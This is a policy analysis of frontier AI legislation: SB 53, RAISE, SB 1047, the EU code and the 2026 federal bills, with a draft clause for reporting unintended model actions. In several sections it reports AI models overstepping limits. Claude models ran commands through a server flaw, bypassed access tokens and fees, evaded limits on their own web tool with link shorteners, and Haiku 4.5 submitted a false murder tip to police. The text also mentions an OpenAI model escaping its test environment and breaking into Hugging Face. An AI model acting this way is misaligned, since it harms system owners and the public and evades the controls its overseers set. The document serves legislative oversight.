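1. **State the harm.** Both laws target a "catastrophic risk", in which a frontier model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The number of victims was a choice. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier text of SB 53 with a threshold of 100 deaths, and a later analysis for the California Legislature gives 50.

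2. **Choose the duty.** A law can require a company to publish, report, test, fix or stop something. The evidence has to be strong enough for the duty. If tests cannot yet separate dangerous models from safe ones, that finding supports a duty to test and disclose better than it supports a ban. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE prescribes a particular test. SB 53 has developers describe how they "approach" risks and RAISE how they "handle" them, which Gluck thinks may signal slightly more interest in what companies do in practice.

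3. **Say who is covered.** Both laws put some duties on every developer that trains a frontier model and heavier ones on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. RAISE exempts universities doing academic research and applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

4. **Define the trigger.** This is the fact that switches the duty on. It can be an amount of compute, a release, an incident or a date. Under SB 53, for example, releasing a frontier model triggers a transparency report, while large developers must send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models every three months.

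5. **Name the responsible office.** The earlier SB 53 text sent incident reports to the Attorney General; the final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services. New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services.

6. **Set deadlines and penalties.** SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. RAISE allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a developer could treat it as a cost of doing business.

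7. **Provide staff and a budget.** An office with no staff will file the reports unread. RAISE charges large developers a share of what it costs to run the programme, so the office depends less on the state's annual budget.

8. **Add a review date.** SB 53 allows California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions before 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. RAISE gives the regulator direct power to make rules.

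### The incident

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms they should not have, got round restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

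In one case, reported by Hutchinson (2026) in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, it submitted a first-person tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

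Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. It actually lasted 81 days, 72 of them before Anthropic found the tip. A rule that only shortened the reporting deadline would have addressed just the 9 days between finding the tip and telling the police.

The case also rules out two obvious definitions of an incident. Defining it as a model disobeying its developer would miss this case, because Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. If the definition instead required that the website's owner had not agreed to the action, a company could argue that a public tip form invites anyone to write in.

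### A draft clause

A clause that avoids both problems could read as follows:

> **Reports of unintended actions by AI models**
>
> (1) This section applies to a company that trains general-purpose AI models and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
>
> (2) A "reportable action" is one in which an AI model, while the company is training, testing or internally using it, does any of the following on a computer system that belongs to someone else:
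>
> (a) sends a public body a tip, complaint, application or other statement that no person approved;
>
> (b) bypasses an access control or a payment requirement without the owner's permission;
>
> (c) runs commands without the owner's permission; or
>
> (d) causes bodily injury, or damage above $10,000.
>
> An action is reportable whether or not the company's instructions forbade it.
>
> (3) The company must keep a record of every session in which such a model could reach the internet, and must search that record for reportable actions within 30 days of the session.
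>
> (4) Within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that a reportable action took place, the company must notify the Office and the owner of the affected system. If the action puts anyone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must notify the emergency authorities within 24 hours.
>
> (5) The report must give the date of the action, the date the company found it, the model, the instructions the model was following, and a short, plain account of what the model did.
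>
> (6) The Office may fine a company up to $1 million for a first breach of this section and up to $3 million for each later one. It may not fine a company for the action itself if the company reported it on time.
>
> (7) The Office must assign at least six staff to this work, and may recover up to $2 million a year from the companies in paragraph (1), in proportion to their revenue.
>
> (8) Each year the Office must publish the number and kinds of reports it received. It may change the amounts in paragraphs (1) and (2)(d) and the period in paragraph (3) by regulation. This section lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it.

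The 72-hour limit and the fines match those in RAISE, and the 24-hour limit is in both laws. The $10,000, the 30 days and the staffing are illustrative. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, six staff would cost $1.5 million and leave $500,000 for secure systems. A sponsor would need an estimate of how many reports to expect before defending those numbers in a hearing.

The clause covers three of Anthropic's four kinds of behaviour: the server commands, the restricted data and the unapproved forms sent to public bodies. It covers the fourth, the use of link-shortening services, only if a model used them to get past someone else's controls. Evading the company's own web tool may matter a great deal to safety researchers, but including it would add many reports in which no outsider needed a warning.

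Paragraph (3) would cost companies the most, so it needs evidence that they can comply. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of sessions with internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts (about 2%). It published the result on 9 September. So a large developer can search its records on roughly the timescale the clause requires, if it knows which records to search.

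The wording "could reach the internet" matters for the same reason. In all four break-ins, Anthropic's partner had built a test that was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error left it connected. A clause covering only sessions meant to have internet access would not have applied to any of them.

### Whether SB 53 or RAISE would have covered the case

SB 53 was in force when Haiku sent the tip, but RAISE was not. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the governor signed the final version of RAISE in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table still applies both laws to the facts.

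| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations, with a link to New York | Any general-purpose model of a company with revenue above $500 million |
| Events | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | The same | Listed actions on other people's systems |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | At reasonable belief, with a search due within 30 days |
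| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Last day to report the Philadelphia tip, if it counted | 13 October | 1 October | 20 August |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Office and the system's owner |

The tip would not have counted as a "critical safety incident" under either law. Three of the four kinds of incident they define are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury or, in Gluck's summary, loss of property. None of these three happened in Philadelphia.

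The fourth concerns deception, but Haiku's false tip does not appear to fit it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the final New York wording, which covers a model that deceives its *developer* to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The tip could have misled the police, but there is no sign that Haiku tried to hide it from Anthropic.

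Haiku 4.5 may also fall outside both laws, because it is one of Anthropic's small models and may well have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold but does not require it, and RAISE does neither.

If the tip had counted, both laws' time limits would have started when Anthropic found it on 28 September. Anthropic told the police nine days later, which was within California's 15 days but six days past New York's 72 hours. Neither law would have shortened the 72 days in which nobody noticed the tip. The gap is longer for the January break-in, where a limit that starts at discovery would have begun about seven months after the event. The analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53's limit as 15 days "of the incident", while Gluck counts from discovery. In the Philadelphia case, counting from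 the incident would move the deadline from 13 October to 2 August.

The police might not have heard from the state either. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows California officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. A city police department in Pennsylvania is none of these. New York's regulator has more discretion and may share reports with other government bodies. The draft clause avoids the problem by making the company tell the owner of the affected system directly.

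The contents of the report need less change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it arose from internal use of the model. The clause adds the date of discovery, which would let the Office measure how long companies take to notice an incident. It also adds the model's instructions, which explain much of what went wrong in this case.

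California and New York had reason to define incidents narrowly. They wrote their laws to prevent catastrophes, and an office that receives thousands of reports about web forms may overlook a report of a serious incident. A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, which is why the clause both requires a search and protects companies that report on time. But minor incidents are evidence about serious ones. The behaviour Anthropic calls persistence led to little harm on a police tip site, but the same tendency could do much more harm in a model with access to a power company's network. An office that hears only about deaths and billion-dollar losses would learn of this tendency late.

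No official count exists yet to settle this. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. If it contains very few incidents after a year in which several companies disclosed unintended behaviour, the definition is probably too narrow.

### How a compute threshold ages

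SB 53 and RAISE both use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators chose training compute partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But compute is only a stand-in for capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The number of operations required will fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months. The estimate is uncertain, but a slower rate would only delay this. At threefold a year, the requirement would fall below the threshold after about 25 months.

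The compute thresholds in California and New York law may already exclude some models that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counts operations as the statutes do, those models are not "frontier models" under either state's law. Anthropic may still be a "frontier developer", since training one model above the threshold is enough, and it publishes safety documents for its models anyway. But neither law would require a transparency report for models below the threshold, or a report if one of them caused a critical safety incident.

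A fixed threshold can also become too broad over time. If developers keep spending more on training, ordinary models will eventually cross it, and companies that pose little risk will have to comply. Lowering the threshold each year to keep up with gains in efficiency makes this worse, because it brings in ever smaller developers. Treaty limits on compute have the same problem and are harder to amend.

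### Other triggers

A capability test measures what legislators care about more directly than a compute threshold does. The law could apply to any model that scores above a set level on, say, a test of cyberattack ability, however little compute it took to train. But the result comes only after training, so the test cannot trigger duties that should apply beforehand. The result also depends on how well the test is run, and developers who want to avoid the duty have little reason to draw out a model's full ability. A capability trigger therefore works best where an independent evaluator runs the test, which again depends on staff and money.

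A developer's size is much easier to check, since companies already keep accounts. A size test also covers all of a company's models, which is why the draft clause uses revenue and would have covered Haiku. But a revenue test can miss a small company with a dangerous model, such as a well-funded start-up that has not sold anything yet. To cover such start-ups, a drafter could add spending on AI research as an alternative test.

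A threshold based on spending on a single model goes out of date quickly, as SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, illustrates. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the further training that produced R1, so the true cost was closer to $100 million than it suggests. Even so, a model near the frontier could have fallen below the threshold in the bill's first year.

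Winter and Bullock recommend leaving the definition of a frontier model to a regulator, which can change it faster than a legislature can pass a new bill. They acknowledge that this has drawbacks. An earlier text of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them. Companies also have less say over an agency's decisions than over a bill, and courts may object if an agency decides questions of great economic importance without clear limits.

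The right trigger for a duty depends on how burdensome the duty is. Reporting an incident takes a company a few hours, so there is little harm in applying the duty to every model from a large developer. Outside testing before each release is expensive, so it needs a narrower trigger. For testing, a drafter could keep a compute threshold as the default and let the regulator add a model below it on evidence of dangerous capability, as EU officials already can. The statute could also make the threshold expire after two years unless the regulator renews it, so that it gets reviewed even if nobody notices it is out of date.

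### The case against early detail

Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, and Bullock, a researcher there, have a broader objection to writing detailed rules now. They think AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that little is known about what such systems will do. They argue that governments have a poor record of predicting technology, citing the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. Rules are also hard to remove once companies and officials have organised themselves around them.

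Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. Preparing means collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, hiring experts and giving agencies flexible powers. Some rules could take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a test showing that a model has a dangerous capability. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this preparation, because they think even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would repay the cost many times over. A budget committee is unlikely to accept that reasoning, because it would justify almost any project with a small chance of helping.

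The main reply is that capacity and authority also depend on detailed legal text. An agency cannot demand information from a company until a law specifies whom it may ask and for what. Winter and Bullock give the example of a rule proposed by the Biden administration, under which developers would have regularly reported safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. But the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, an older law that critics thought did not fit, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A short statute written for the purpose would have been harder to undo.

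An agency that can change a threshold by regulation may weaken it under pressure from a company or a president. The reported contacts between staff at the US testing centre and a White House office show why that worry is reasonable. A drafter can limit the risk by letting the agency tighten a threshold by regulation but requiring a vote of the legislature to loosen it. Companies will object that this arrangement works only against them, and winning their support may require a set date for reviewing whether to tighten or loosen the threshold.

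There is less disagreement about incident reporting than the argument over detail suggests. Winter and Bullock favour reporting requirements because they cost companies little and give regulators practice at handling sensitive information. They would prefer federal requirements, since few states can store detailed reports securely or make much use of them. That is a fair criticism of SB 53 and RAISE, and it would also apply to the draft clause if a state adopted it, though New York's fees on developers could pay for some of the missing expertise.

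Their objection is much stronger against a statute that fixes how to test a model or which safeguards a developer must use. Those methods can change within a year, and a company required to follow an outdated one may have less time for a better one. Such details belong in regulations or technical standards, while the statute settles who must act, which office is in charge and how that office is funded.

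## Getting a draft into law

A draft has no legal effect until a legislator introduces it and a majority passes it, and others can change any of its wording along the way. Since 2024, safety researchers and advocacy groups have helped shape frontier AI laws in California and New York, though legislators and governors removed most of the demanding provisions before enactment. Congress has not passed a comparable bill. In the EU, independent experts wrote detailed rules for general-purpose models under a law that already called for them.

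### The route from outside text to statute

Only a member of Congress can introduce a federal bill. A member who likes an outside draft becomes its sponsor and usually sends it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, where nonpartisan lawyers rewrite it to fit existing law. The bill then goes to one or more committees, and most bills get no further. Committee staff advise the chair on whether to hold a hearing, collect objections from companies and agencies, and prepare amendments for the markup, a session where members vote on the text.

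A bill that clears committee needs floor time, which each chamber's leaders control. In the Senate it usually also needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any still pending when this one ends on 3 January 2027.

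State legislatures work in much the same way, but the terms can be confusing. In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and its "sponsor" is an outside group that asked for the bill and often helped draft it.

### Policy windows

A policy window is a short period, often after a crisis, in which lawmakers are ready to act on a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that run largely independently: the problems that officials worry about, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A window opens when an advocate can join a ready proposal to a pressing problem while the politics are favourable. Until then, specialists keep a proposal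 alive if they think it would work, it fits officials' values and the government could afford it. Windows can open without warning or on a schedule, for instance when an expiring law or an annual budget forces a vote.

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), the blogger gabsherm applies this to AI and makes the strong claim that proposals, relationships and trust developed before a crisis determine the content of crisis laws "almost entirely". The essay gives three cases.

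| Law | Text that existed before the crisis | Who wrote it | Time from crisis to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue (2008) | Treasury contingency plan | Treasury officials | 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed |
| Cyber incident reporting law (2022) | Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission | A commission that Congress created | 15 months after the SolarWinds hack became public |
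| PATRIOT Act (2001) | Surveillance proposals awaiting support | Mainly government lawyers | 45 days after the September 11 attacks |

The bank rescue only partly fits the claim, because its main idea came from an early plan but Congress wrote most of the conditions during the crisis. gabsherm traces its terms to a three-page proposal that the Treasury drafted months earlier, but there were two documents. In April 2008 Treasury officials wrote a contingency plan of about ten pages, known as "Break the Glass", in which they considered buying $500 billion of mortgage assets from banks. In the three-page text, written in September after Lehman Brothers had failed, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion with no review by the courts. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September. The act that passed four days later released the money in stages, created oversight bodies and limited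 executives' pay.

The cyber case shows the value of preparation more clearly, but not the importance of a crisis. The Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020, nine months before the public learned that hackers had entered US agencies through SolarWinds software. Congress put about two dozen of the recommendations into the annual defence bill, which it passed days before the hack became public. Those recommendations needed a bill that passes every year and supporters in Congress, and the commission had both, since four commissioners were sitting members. gabsherm reports that the government carried out roughly 80% of the recommendations within five years, which is better evidence for the value of access to Congress than for the importance of a crisis. Even after the 2022 reporting law passed, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, still had to define by regulation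 which incidents companies must report.

gabsherm acknowledges that in all three cases the legislation came from relationships inside government. The Treasury did not have to look for a sponsor, while an advocacy group does. The cases also all ended in a law. To know how much a ready draft helps, one would have to count the drafts that were ready and failed anyway.

The summer of 2026 is a useful test case because nobody chose it for its outcome. In July an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, using text they had first published in June. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape in the announcement from Trahan's office. In August another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing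 models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Rep. Lieu's office also cited the escape when it announced a bill to require a shutdown capability. Rep. Whitesides's office presented a bill on monitoring self-improving AI as a direct response to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies.

In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, the White House signed its voluntary Accord with the companies. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and policy streams were present, but the political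 stream was missing. Prepared text let legislators respond within days but could not secure the votes they needed.

This is a reason to prepare for scheduled opportunities as well as crises, including the annual defence bill, the opening of a new Congress, and the review dates in existing laws. gabsherm advises building relationships with legislative staff over years, keeping proposals short, and circulating them before anyone needs them. This advice suits both situations.

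### SB 1047: who wrote it, and why it failed

Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, and was its legal author. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) names him as the author and three outside groups as co-sponsors, meaning that they promoted the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice. Safety researchers founded the first of these. Wiener's press office, on the California Senate website, and the California State Assembly's analysis list the same three groups. The distinction between author and co-sponsor explains most of the disagreement over who wrote the bill, which some accounts credit to Wiener and others to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco. Wiener said that the text drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on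 AI, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the bill.

The version that the Judiciary Committee considered in April 2024 was far stricter than anything in force in the US today. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making a mass-casualty weapon significantly easier to build, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not exclude this possibility would have had to be able to shut the model down completely, adopt a safety protocol, and refrain from training or releasing the model while an unreasonable risk remained. A new Frontier Model Division would have overseen these rules. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify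 their customers.

By 2025 several developers could not have made that certification for biological weapons, so the stricter duties would have applied to them.

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, attributes the August changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. The amendments dropped the perjury penalty and the new division, required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" of safety, and exempted people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. The bill kept the shutdown duty and a yearly outside audit, which Fortune (2024) described shortly before the final vote.

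The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists Elon Musk and Anthropic among its supporters, and Democratic members of Congress among its opponents. The amendments had won over part of the industry and a majority of legislators, but the largest developers were also lobbying Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller models could be just as dangerous.

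### What survived in SB 53 and RAISE

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked a group of experts for recommendations. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended public information about developers' safety practices, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The report did not endorse any bill, but Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

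New York's RAISE Act began with stronger terms. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which legislators passed in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought most of the wording into line with SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

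| Provision | SB 1047 as first heard | SB 53 | RAISE, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes, sent to the state | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Full shutdown capability | Yes, for models not shown to be safe | No | No |
| Bar on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| New state office | Frontier Model Division | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |
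| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | $1 million | $1 million |

The highest fine for a first violation fell from $20 million to $1 million for a model that cost $200 million to develop, excluding labour. The duties to disclose remained. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the general shift in state bills from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. The weak evidence was probably another reason, since it supports a duty to disclose better than it supports a ban.

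Advocates who lose a provision can sometimes win it elsewhere, as they did with outside audits in Illinois. Three states now have frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California's SB 53 also left many choices to officials. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. One co-author, Cuéllar, co-led the governor's expert group, an example of how long the same experts can stay involved with a rule.

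### The EU code: experts with a mandate

The AI Act sets out duties for providers of general-purpose models in broad terms and calls for a code of practice to fill in the details. In 2024 the EU AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the working group on technical measures against the most serious risks. Around 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups took part. The chairs published three drafts for comment, then the final text on 10 July 2025.

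More of the researchers' draft survived here than in California. Signatories promise to test their most capable models before release, define levels of risk they will not accept, and generally bring in outside evaluators. This is largely because the chairs did not need a sponsor or a vote in parliament, and because a company that refuses to sign must still satisfy the AI Act in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

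Companies still influenced the text. The third draft moved several risks, including those to fundamental rights, onto a list that developers only had to consider. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model providers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Publishing each draft let outsiders see what had changed, which is rarely possible when a governor's office negotiates in private.

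### Drafts without a sponsor

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had no mandate and no senior legislator behind it. No member of Congress introduced its Responsible AI Act, and by May 2025 the group was publicly appealing for money to stay open. The three main federal bills now under consideration would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, as CAIP had recommended. Senator Romney had proposed the same thing, however, so CAIP may not deserve the credit.

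People who want lighter rules write draft bills too. Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has written a full draft statute. It defines anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. SB 1047 ended up with a $10 million exemption on this point. Legislative staff looking for text in a hurry will find drafts with very different aims, and the one they start from will shape the negotiation.

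### The federal proposals of 2026

The FRONTIER Act went through three versions in six months. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the seven weeks between draft and bill as fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, awaiting action. Trahan has since revised it.

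The state laws visibly influenced the July text. The bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) defines catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 does, with the same casualty and damage thresholds for a single incident. The June draft had left out "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill also borrows the idea of published safety frameworks, which CSIS identifies as the core of an emerging consensus on frontier rules. Unlike California's law, the bill would have an Under Secretary of Commerce license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check the largest developers, and would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

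Two stronger bills followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act and judge SAFE the strongest. SAFE is also the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican and Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revision.

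The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September and Reason covered in November, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but set out a tougher plan than that bill in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

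None of these proposals is law. They differ most in who could stop a model and what that person would need to show.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who could block a model | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator in the Commerce Department | A judgement that the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards to apply |
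| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Nothing: a developer may not release a model until it has approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | A judgement that release would be unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet government standards |
| Anthropic's circulated draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk |
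| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government | A judgement that training is too risky |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Depends on the trait | Congress, through the ban itself | Superintelligence or a listed precursor trait |

The last column matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose nobody can rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait until the regulator was satisfied. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could decide that the doubt itself made release unacceptable. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which it could not do with inconclusive tests. But a licensing system would also hold back harmless models whenever the tests were poor or the regulator was slow.

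Staffing affects all of this. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology wrote of another pre-release testing plan that the requirement could be enforced only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up with new models. It added that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. That favours SAFE's approach, provided Congress pays for the evaluators. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues instead that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers would adapt better. But competition could also reward verifiers who go easy on their clients, so the regulator would need to be willing to withdraw licences.

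SAFE goes further than the others on AI that builds AI. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues see its timetable as the biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If algorithms keep improving at the sixfold yearly rate estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold in those 18 months.

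### Dilution and preemption

Dilution is harder to judge during negotiations than afterwards. SB 1047's sponsors accepted many cuts and still lost, while Bores and Gounardes accepted a weaker RAISE Act and got a law, with an office that can now write rules. A sponsor can decide in advance which provision makes the bill worth passing. For a disclosure bill, that might be an official's power to demand documents, without which nobody could check what the companies publish.

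Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, can leave the public with less protection than before. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to get round a procedural rule. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

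The Great American AI Act paired preemption of state laws with real safety duties, which made it harder to judge. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted critics who called it a "giveaway to the AI industry", and noted that the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought that as written it was worse than no law because it overrode so many state laws.

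The July bill was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Trahan credited one critic, the advocacy group Public Knowledge, with helping to improve the text. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September again combined a power to block models with preemption. Two days later, ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked senators in a coalition letter for binding federal standards that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws.

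Open criticism of a published draft evidently can change it, but this may make the bill harder to pass. The main benefit of a federal law for companies already subject to several state laws is a single national rule, and without it they have less reason to help the bill pass. A possible compromise is to override only state duties that the federal law matches or exceeds, and only once the federal regulator has the staff to enforce the federal duties.

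### Who may lobby, and who pays the drafter

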